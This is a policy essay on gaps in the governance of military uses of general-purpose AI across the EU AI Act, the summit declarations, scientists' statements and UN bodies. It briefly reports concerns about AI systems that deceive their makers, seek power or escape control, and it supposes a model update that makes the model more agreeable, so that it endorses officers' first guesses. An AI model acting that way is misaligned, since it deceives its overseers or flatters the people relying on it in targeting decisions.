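A company takes on duties under the EU's AI Act as soon as it puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI regulates models, while most of the rest regulates systems, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out. That chapter took effect on 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines. The company has to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the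 model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The developer of such a model must also assess and reduce the risks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that makes bioweapons easier to develop, for which the usual remedy is to restrict access. The company still has all these duties after the sale to the ministry, because it sells the same model to civilians. But none of them specifically requires the company to test whether the model gives good military advice.

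The ministry uses the planning tool only for military purposes, so the Act does not apply to it. The ministry therefore does not have even the mild duty to support its staff's understanding of AI, or any obligation to meet the standards for "high-risk" systems. Article 14, for instance, requires developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and stop them, which are abilities that an officer approving a long list of recommendations needs.

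To give the officer this protection, legislators would have to delete the exclusion and also add military planning to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes policing, hiring and border control. Even for uses already on the list, the 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027.

Training a leading model further on exercise reports probably does not make the ministry its new provider. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, the Commission treats an organisation that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used for the original training. The ministry's training would use far less.

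The law becomes unclear if the company then makes a separate version only for armed forces, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov for national security customers. Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" and does not mention models. The same article's research exclusions cover "AI systems or AI models", wording that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) emphasises when discussing scientific research. Read literally, the difference suggests that legislators deliberately left models out of the military exclusion. A company selling a purely military model in the EU would then still have to provide documentation and, for the largest models, a risk assessment.

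There are good arguments against the literal reading. Article 2(3) begins with a rule that the whole Act leaves member states' national security powers untouched, and the reasons in recital 24 apply to military models as much as to military systems. The exclusion might also depend on how the model is delivered. The European Commission counts an interface as a component of a system, so a military model with a chat window is arguably an excluded system, while the bare model file is not. The drafters probably did not mean the exclusion to depend on whether a model comes with an interface.

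The Act requires model providers to give information to businesses that build on their models, but the contractor may not be able to demand it because its own product is outside the Act. Without that information, the people who build the planning tool might know less about the model's weaknesses than the developer of a consumer app built on the same model.

### Exclusions outside the EU

Other countries have written similar exclusions. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined nineteen countries and the EU. These jurisdictions, which include Britain, India, Israel, Brazil and South Korea, are influential in AI regulation but host no developer of the most advanced models. They report that exclusions comparable to the EU's recur across the sample, but they do not count them.

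The survey also excludes defence and national security, because governments often do not publish their rules on military AI. A researcher who finds no rules cannot tell whether they are secret or do not exist, so any count would be incomplete in a way that nobody could correct. The choice is sensible, but it means that one of the most detailed comparisons of national AI rules contains no information about armed forces. The sample also deliberately omits the United States and China.

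Only 22 percent of the civilian provisions recorded in the sample are in binding law, and no sampled jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. In most of these countries, a defence exclusion therefore exempts military AI from very little, because even civilian developers have few binding duties.

### Secrecy, agreement and the blurred line

Secrecy is the most practical argument for excluding defence. A civilian regulator checking a planning tool would need to see classified data and perhaps the plans themselves, and recital 24 refers to the "operational needs" of national security work. But this argument only concerns who should inspect the tool, and a defence ministry's own inspectorate or a parliamentary committee with security clearance could check it against a public standard. Secrecy also doesn't explain why the convention's drafters attached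 human rights conditions to the national security paragraph but none to the defence paragraph, since intelligence agencies are at least as secretive as armies.

Supporters can also argue that there would have been no agreement without the exclusions. Eleven non-European states, including the United States and Israel, helped to negotiate the convention, and they would probably have refused a treaty that bound their armed forces. Governments have accepted similar limits in UN mandates on AI. But there is little evidence that the convention's exclusion was part of a bargain. The explanatory report cites only the Statute, and the European Commission gave the same reason when it later proposed a Council decision on the convention, according to EU Monitor. The drafting history of the AI Act supports the argument somewhat better, because the presidency of the member states' council proposed widening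 the exclusion and the Act needed the member states' approval.

The main objection is that general-purpose AI makes the boundary unworkable. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University told Tech Policy Press (*Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*) that the line between civilian and military AI is "increasingly blurred" and that the Act does not explicitly address systems with both uses. Recital 24 does address them, but the articles offer little on the subject beyond the words "exclusively" and "in so far". ECNL went further and argued that nobody can define in advance a technology used exclusively for national security. It pointed out that governments had bought Pegasus in the name of national security and allegedly also used it for law enforcement.

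ECNL's argument is convincing for police and intelligence work, where the same officers may use the same tool on a drug gang one day and a bomb threat the next. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's 2025 guidelines call for a narrow reading of the exclusions, which could help in such mixed cases. The Act's boundary is quite workable for the planning tool. Even on a narrow reading, the tool falls outside the Act because drafting a campaign plan is a military purpose, however many civilians use the underlying model.

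Neither text prevents a national parliament in Europe from legislating on command software. The argument from competence even supports such legislation, because it assigns the responsibility to national governments. A German or Polish statute could require a ministry to test a planning tool after every change of model, or to record which recommendations an officer rejected. Some ministries may already have internal rules like these, but citizens and allies cannot rely on them while they remain unpublished.

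## AI safety summits and scientists' risk statements

The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention create legal duties, so their drafters had to write in any exemption for armed forces. Governments at AI safety summits and scientists who publish joint warnings produce risk statements, which name dangers of AI but are not binding. These statements can therefore omit military command without an explicit exemption. Some still explicitly exclude military uses. Others don't mention them, or use general phrases such as "human oversight" that could apply to an army but don't make anyone responsible for applying them.

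### The four summit declarations

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that misuse or loss of control of the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not mention armed forces, weapons or defence, and the areas it lists where AI is already in use, such as housing and justice, are all civilian.

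Two phrases in the Bletchley Declaration could apply to military command if read broadly. The governments agreed that "appropriate human oversight" needs attention, but they said this in a paragraph about daily life and did not specify who should oversee what. They also promised to work through "existing international fora" but named none. The REAIM summits on military AI had begun nine months earlier, so some diplomats may have assumed that the subject was already being addressed there.

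The summit's purpose partly explains why its declaration leaves open who governs AI in military command. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain convened the summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The declaration accordingly gives the companies that build these models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. This helps armed forces somewhat, because a model its developer tested well is also safer in a headquarters. But a developer's tests cannot show how far tired staff officers will rely on the model when choosing targets under time pressure.

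The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two texts, and China joined neither. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Like its predecessor, it does not mention military use. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It comes close to limiting its scope, because the ministers recognised their role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. The ordinary Claude and ChatGPT clearly fit that description. Claude Gov is harder to place because Anthropic sells it, but not to the public.

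The ministers also called it a severe risk if a model could help "non-state actors" obtain chemical or biological weapons. They reminded states of their duties under the treaties that ban such weapons, but did not discuss how a state might use a model in its own armed forces. Khlaaf and her colleagues criticized the same narrow focus in American policy later that year.

One criterion in the ministerial statement would have suited military command well. The ministers wrote that governments judging a model's risks may consider "the broader system into which an AI model may be integrated". This fairly describes what Palantir did when it built Claude into Maven. A government applying this criterion would examine the databases a model can read and the actions its output can trigger. But the ministers planned to work out risk thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, and did not mention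 defence ministries.

The third summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris in February 2025, made the exclusion of military AI explicit. A footnote limits the summit's statement to "civil applications and use of AI only". The footnote already appears in the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) three days before the summit opened, so it was not a last-minute concession. It is also in the AI Action Summit's published *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

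The drafters justified the limit as being "in line with the approach of previous Summits". No other explanation appears in any of the four summits' declarations, and this one cites a precedent without giving a reason for it. The Bletchley and Seoul texts contain no such limit. Diplomats may have had an unwritten understanding, or the French hosts may have assumed that a policy existed because neither text addressed the subject.

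The rest of the Paris text does not fully fit the footnote. It called for a global reflection on AI that would include respect for "humanitarian law", another name for the law of armed conflict, which has little to do with civil uses of AI. The drafters did not develop the point, so perhaps they copied the term from a standard list of legal fields.

According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the Paris statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain was worried about the challenge AI poses to national security. That concern is separate from limits on its own armed forces, which Britain had not put into the Bletchley text when it was the host.

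The fourth summit met in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists as endorsers 87 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, as well as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Counts vary because some endorsements came late. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations, and the Indian government magazine New India Samachar (2026) later reported 91.

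The New Delhi declaration does not mention military use or repeat the Paris footnote. Most of it concerns access to computing, skills, energy and economic growth. On security, the endorsers agreed that it was important to better understand "potential security aspects" and recognised voluntary, industry-led measures. The United States and Iran both endorsed the declaration and were at war a week after its release. The American use of Claude in that war did not violate the declaration.

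### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its scope matters because the assessment is the closest thing governments have to a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) covers only general-purpose AI at least as capable as the leading models of the day. It distinguishes this from narrow AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones. It notes that militaries also use narrow AI, but places such topics outside its scope, stating that they "are covered in other fora". The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), has the same passage and gives lethal autonomous weapons as its example.

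Read literally, the passage excludes only narrow military AI. It would leave out the computer-vision model that draws boxes around vehicles in Maven, but not the language model that drafts a brief for a general, because the language model is general-purpose. The passage was probably written with weapons in mind, without considering models that draft briefs. A reader could easily take it to mean that other forums are adequately handling all military uses of AI, although most of the diplomacy there also concerns weapons.

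The sentence no longer appears in the scope statement of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report covers "AI models and systems capable of performing a wide variety of tasks", with no exception for military ones. It narrows its subject to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves broader concerns such as privacy and bias to other assessments, including that of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

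The 2026 edition's definition is broad enough to include a language model in a military headquarters, but none of its eight chapters on particular risks is about armed forces. They cover dangers such as criminal content, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control and effects on jobs.

Some of the findings still apply to command software. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still struggle to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks. A targeting staff would want to know about these weaknesses and how often officers catch such errors, but published research offers little evidence on the second point while armed forces keep the data classified. This lack of public evidence is a more likely obstacle to a military chapter than a formal government veto, since the writing team had full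 discretion over the content.

### Statements by scientists and companies

The best-known scientists' warning is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The sentence mentions nuclear war only as a comparison and does not describe how AI might cause extinction.

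The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk named no specific danger from AI, although its organisers knew about the military ones. Within weeks of its release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, and two colleagues published "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", which warned of a military race in which armed forces hand more and more decisions to machines.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on five red lines, which concern AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, help to design weapons of mass destruction, conduct serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. The weapons line applies to any actor, so it is broader than the Seoul ministers' concern with non-state groups, but it covers only help with designing a weapon, not with planning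 a military campaign. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for human control of advanced AI, meaning that people must be able to restrain a system that escapes or deceives them.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025 is the exception, because its organisers named military command. More than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples of possible prohibitions include bans on giving AI systems nuclear launch authority or critical command-and-control decisions, and on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. These examples appear in the explanatory material, but the signed text leaves the choice of red lines to governments. Even if governments adopted the nuclear example in full, it would not apply to a conventional target list or to software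 that only advises an officer.

A year later, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, a voluntary one-page text. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from the Western Journal, a partisan conservative outlet, quotes the operative passages at length. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of these measures. The dangers listed are cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. None of the quoted passages mentions military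 use.

The monitoring promise covers "training and deployment", and deployment could include a military network. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would find that promise harder to keep there than OpenAI would with its cloud service. The companies also promised to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", but a model that quickly ranks 1,000 targets for an officer who has no time to check them would meet that standard, because it is doing what its customer intended.

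The Accord also places no obligations on Palantir, which decides how a model connects to the rest of Maven. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Palantir's Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The signatories gave the government no role in checking compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Trump signed as president and commands the armed forces that use these models, but the Accord leaves all four layers of control to the companies.

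The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is the most explicit about excluding military AI. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the group behind it, which included contributors from Huawei, Alibaba and several Western institutes. The group recognised military applications as "an important part of AI safety governance" but declined to examine them, citing its research focus. It assessed how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, even though the assessment concerned civilian uses, where there is far less secrecy than in military ones.

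### Exclusion, silence and general wording

In the table, "unmentioned" means that the text does not mention the use of AI in military command. None of these texts assigns the subject to a named body.

| Text | Date | Parties | Military command | Body assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk statement | May 2023 | Scientists and company heads | Unmentioned | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Unmentioned; general wording on human oversight | None; "existing international fora" |
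| Beijing red lines | March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | Unmentioned; names weapons design | None |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, without China | Unmentioned | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Unmentioned; general wording on human oversight | None |
| *International AI Safety Report* | January 2025 | Independent experts | Narrow military AI excluded; general-purpose military AI not addressed in the scope passage | None; "other fora" |
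| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, without the US and UK | Excluded | None |
| Call for red lines | September 2025 | More than 200 public figures | Nuclear command named as an example | None; asks governments for an agreement |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | Over 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and organisations | Unmentioned in the scope statement | None |
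| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, China and Russia | Unmentioned | None |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Trump and six companies | Unmentioned in the quoted passages | None; company boards oversee their own controls |
| World Internet Conference report | November 2026 | Experts from companies, universities and institutes | Excluded, though described as important | None |

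An explicit exclusion is the most transparent of the three kinds of omission. Anyone who reads the Paris footnote knows that the statement does not apply to armed forces. Critics can quote the footnote, and a government that dislikes the limit can propose deleting the footnote at the next summit.

The Bletchley Declaration's silence on military AI leaves more room for interpretation than an explicit exclusion would. One government could argue that its principles apply to all frontier AI, including a rival's military models, while another could reply that the summit covered only civilian technology. The text doesn't clearly support either reading. This is of some use to diplomats who want to raise military AI later, because nothing in the declaration rules it out. But the ambiguity also means that an army can ignore the declaration without anyone being able to show a breach.

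General wording such as "human oversight" is the easiest to mistake for a rule. In the safety texts, it mostly means that people can notice and stop a model that misbehaves. But a commander needs enough time and information to judge whether a recommendation is sound. A model that follows instructions but produces a bad target list is still under human control in the scientists' sense. Admiral Cooper's assurance about final human authority in Iran would satisfy almost any of these phrases.

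### What brevity buys

Leaving out a divisive subject brings in signatures. Hendrycks told the Associated Press that the organisers kept the 2023 statement short so that scientists who disagreed about the most likely dangers or the best remedies could all sign it. Scientists with such differences did sign, which made it much harder for politicians to dismiss the fear of extinction as the concern of a few eccentrics.

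At the Bletchley summit, the United States and China endorsed a common description of frontier risks that did not mention command systems. Any sentence about those systems would probably have needed approval from both countries' defence ministries, and the two governments might have ended up with no joint text at all. The summit also started a series of scientific reports. Research on why models deceive their users or fail at simple tasks is also useful to armed forces, even if its sponsors never mention them.

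A signature on a risk statement shows very little about what the signatory will accept. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both signed the extinction statement. Less than three years later, their companies gave the Pentagon opposite answers on "all lawful" uses. Neither man contradicted the statement, and nobody could have used it to predict the difference.

An omission can also become a precedent. The Paris drafters excluded military command on the grounds that Bletchley and Seoul had left it out. Anyone who now proposes to include it at a summit has to argue against that precedent, although no declaration records a decision to set it.

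More than 200 prominent people signed the call for red lines despite the nuclear example, which suggests that some drafters overestimate how much support they would lose by mentioning AI in military command. This is only modest evidence, because the example was outside the signed text and the signatories were individuals without armed forces to constrain. The organisers had also picked the easiest military case, since the American and Chinese presidents had already affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. A sentence about language models in conventional targeting would have been a much stronger test of support.

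## The separate civilian and military tracks at the United Nations

The United Nations, to which nearly every state belongs, handles civilian and military AI separately, even though a civilian model used in a military headquarters involves both. Diplomats who work on development and digital policy deal with civilian AI, while the General Assembly's First Committee, which is responsible for disarmament and international security, deals with military AI. The main texts on the civilian side contain clauses that exclude military AI.

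### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation. The Compact covers internet access, data and AI. An opening paragraph limits all its objectives, principles and commitments to "the non-military domain", without explanation.

Negotiators added the limit late, in the United Nations draft that followed the one of 26 June 2024. The 26 June draft still cited international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The final version lists the UN Charter and human rights law among the legal foundations for digital cooperation, but not humanitarian law. It is more consistent than the Paris summit statement, which kept its reference to humanitarian law.

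In the Pact's main text, the same leaders promised to keep assessing the risks of military applications of AI. They agreed at one summit to work on both civilian and military AI, but in different parts of the document and with different diplomats to follow up.

The fullest criticism of this arrangement comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) report that the Compact talks largely excluded the question of how states or others could turn civilian advances in AI into weapons, because military use was out of scope, while the REAIM summits and the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) stayed "laser-focused" on AI development in the military domain. SIPRI ran the project jointly with the UN's disarmament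 office and consulted more than 200 experts. The point is a brief remark in the introduction and does not come from a study of the negotiating records, but the successive drafts of the Compact are consistent with it.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Compact called for two new bodies, and the General Assembly created them on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and other groups.

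The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) repeats the Compact's limit more strongly. It confines itself and the work of both bodies to civilian AI, and adds that they "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, negotiators also added this limit late, in the third revision in June 2025.

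The limit is in the preamble, which usually explains a resolution and gives no instructions, so a lawyer could argue that it does not bind the Panel. In practice, any government that disliked a chapter on targeting software could cite the limit, and the Panel would struggle to defend the chapter.

The preamble also narrows the topics listed further down. One topic for the Dialogue is "robust human oversight" of AI systems in line with international law. An officer approving a list of recommended targets would be a good case study, but participants can only discuss oversight by civilians such as doctors and bank clerks.

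The United States voted against the appointment of the Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay also against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations press release. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called the appointments a foundational step toward a global scientific understanding of AI. The Panel first met in New York on 3 March.

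The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subject areas, one of which combines "security, systems and environmental implications". Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, warned on the report's release that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI was growing, and that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. His warning applies as much to a general staff that uses such systems as to a hospital.

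Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose writers are free to add a chapter on armed forces. The Panel's members would have to persuade the General Assembly to change their mandate before they could cover the subject.

The first Global Dialogue was scheduled for Geneva in the week after the report. By November, new co-chairs were preparing the second, to be held in New York in 2027. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, advises them to use the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass". The co-chairs also have to consult governments on priorities for international AI governance, and those consultations are likewise limited to non-military AI.

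### What the First Committee has done

The UN General Assembly's first general resolution on military AI came out of the First Committee in 2024. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (resolution 79/239) affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life cycle. It also asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the opportunities and dangers, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Those areas include command software, so the request brought the UN closer to addressing the use of general-purpose AI in military command than anything on the civilian track.

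According to the UN General Assembly voting record, the resolution passed on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The Secretary-General's mid-2025 report summarised the governments' replies and recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI, open to all states.

The Assembly adopted a second resolution on the subject at the end of 2025, which provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, calls it a significant but non-binding political signal and sees it as a move away from a narrow focus on autonomous weapons. That is a fair description of the subject matter, but informal exchanges produce no commitments, and neither resolution specifies how a defence ministry should test a language model or how much time an officer needs to check its output.

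The First Committee also handles separate texts on AI in nuclear command and on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the support for the autonomous weapons text in autumn 2026. Each text covers a particular type of weapon or decision, which makes it easier to campaign for than a resolution about military software in general.

### A model that changes tracks

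The UN's First Committee may discuss a language model used in a military headquarters, because such a model is clearly AI in the military domain once an armed force has adopted it. But the UN splits the model's history between two groups of diplomats, and neither group follows all of it.

Suppose a company trains a language model for the public. The Dialogue can discuss how the company tests it, and the Panel can summarise research on the model's mistakes. A defence ministry then buys the model and connects it to intelligence databases. The Panel cannot cover this military use, even if the model is unchanged and the same mistakes now affect which buildings an army attacks. The First Committee can take it up, but it has no scientific panel of its own and relies mostly on what governments choose to report.

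A few months later, the company updates the model for all its customers. The update makes the model more agreeable, so it endorses officers' first guesses more often. The Dialogue can discuss the update but not its effect on the officers. The First Committee can discuss that effect, but its usual work doesn't include how the company tests and releases civilian products. A rule on passing information from developer to army would be most useful at the sale and at the update, but neither track fully covers either one.

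Even SIPRI's research does not fully cover Claude's role in Maven. Boulanin and colleagues define misuse as using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable. That definition covers a criminal who uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, but not Maven's use of Claude, because Anthropic did not object to uses of that kind.

Two other categories in the study fit better. An accidental risk is an unintended harmful effect of an intended use, such as an officer trusting a summary that omits a school. A structural risk comes from AI's effect on society at large. An example could be rival armies shortening their planning times because each expects the other to do so. A diplomat looking only for misuse of civilian AI would overlook both risks, since the customer is legitimate and the developer has consented.

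### The Russian draft of November 2026

The newest text on the civilian side is a Russian draft resolution supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved it on 24 November 2026. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The 13-point draft still needs a vote of the full Assembly, due in December.

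Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that the draft of the General Assembly's AI resolution, proposed by Russia, explicitly excludes military use. The draft also warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI and calls for wider access for developing countries.

The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions. The UN figure is the better one to use, though the difference doesn't affect the result. Supporters included China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026).

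Among the opponents, the United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that it departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN digital policy process before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to take part in the second Dialogue. EconoTimes reports no objection to the exclusion of military AI, so the two sides may well have agreed on that point.

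*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presents the vote as a victory over Western opposition. But excluding military AI also suits Russia, whose UN envoy has said, according to 72news.ru, that he sees no reason for additional limits on it. Russia and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution on military AI and then sponsored a text on AI that does not apply to their armies. This is not improper, and other governments have similar preferences. Having two tracks lets a state support international governance of civilian AI while resisting it for military AI.

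### The case for two tracks

The two subjects require different knowledge. A diplomat negotiating limits on weapons needs to understand the law of armed conflict and how states check each other's compliance, while someone working on AI for development needs to know why a rural clinic has no computing power. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body when it drafted its 2024 report, observes that much of the discussion of civilian and military AI takes place in "discrete epistemic communities", meaning separate circles of experts. The military circle is older and grew out of a campaign against robot weapons that began around 2009, long before language models were useful to a general staff.

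The Panel would have particular trouble with military AI. Its task is to synthesise existing research, and there is little public research on how officers use language models. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes another difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He warns that such panels depend on a fragile balance between governments, which want assessments that take account of politics, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence. Oweke is writing about scientific panels in general, but a chapter on a major power's targeting software would severely test that balance.

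Supporters of the division also want to protect development work from disputes about arms. Many poorer countries joined the civilian track to get access to computing and training, and they could lose years if the great powers brought their military rivalry into it. Disputes are common in the First Committee, which adopted 63 texts in its 2025 session, 49 of which went to recorded votes, according to the United Nations account of the plenary debate. By contrast, the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote, two months after negotiators limited them to non-military AI. That limit may have helped, though the same revision made many other changes, including to the rules on conflicts of interest.

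### The case against

Events in 2026 weakened the argument that excluding military AI protects civilian negotiations. The United States voted against the Panel's members even though the Panel is not allowed to examine American armed forces. The Russian draft also excluded military AI, and it still split the Second Committee. The 2024 resolution on military AI got 159 votes, about twice as many as the Russian draft on civilian AI. Diplomats had other things to disagree about, including money, technology transfer and who runs the process.

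The argument from expertise is stronger, but it only justifies having two groups of specialists, not barring the Panel from answering a technical question from the First Committee. Research on whether people can detect a language model's errors under time pressure is useful to both groups, and the Panel could summarise it without seeing classified documents. Boulanin and colleagues recommend something similar, asking international organisations to coordinate better so that "institutional silos" do not restrict their efforts. A short joint session would be an easy way to start, although any government could object on the basis of the current mandate.

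The UN Security Council can discuss any threat to international peace, so it does not divide its work into civilian and military tracks. When it discussed AI in September 2026, the United States and China disagreed about whether international governance was desirable. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, the American representative firmly opposed both global governance of AI development and shifting responsibility to international organisations. China called for limits and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position served some major powers' attempt to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

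China's position sounds more favourable to rules on military command, but a general call for limits commits it to little until someone names a system it would have to change. Its vote for the Russian draft two months later did not show whether it would accept such a change, because the draft placed no obligations on any army. Both countries also have a veto in the Security Council, so either could block a binding resolution on command software.

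The Assembly's next scheduled chance to change the limit is its review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. It may then decide whether to continue the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue. A government that wanted the Panel to study military uses of civilian models could propose deleting one clause from the preamble. If the Assembly adopts the Russian draft in December, that government would also have to explain why it wants to reverse a limit the Assembly recently confirmed.

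## Two forums on military AI: REAIM and the autonomous weapons talks

Drafters who exclude armed forces from civilian AI texts often say that other forums cover military AI. Two forums have a clear military mandate. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held since 2023, cover any military use of AI. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Both forums reached important decisions in 2026, but neither produced a rule for the use of language models in military headquarters.

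### Three summit texts

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each summit produced a non-binding text for governments to endorse.

The Hague "call to action" was the vaguest. Governments acknowledged that AI can shape military decisions and promised to work to keep humans responsible for them. The promise concerns decisions as well as weapons, so it covers an officer using an AI-ranked list of targets. Governments also warned that an army may fall behind if it adopts AI late and may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI without enough testing, but they did not commit to any particular test.

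The Seoul "Blueprint for Action" came closer to addressing command software. Governments named command and control among the activities AI could transform, and called for rigorous testing and human involvement. They also agreed that the people concerned should be able to understand, explain and trace what a military AI system produces. An army that took this literally would struggle to use a large language model for targeting, since even the model's developer cannot fully explain why it ranked one building above another. But the Blueprint had no separate rule for general-purpose models.

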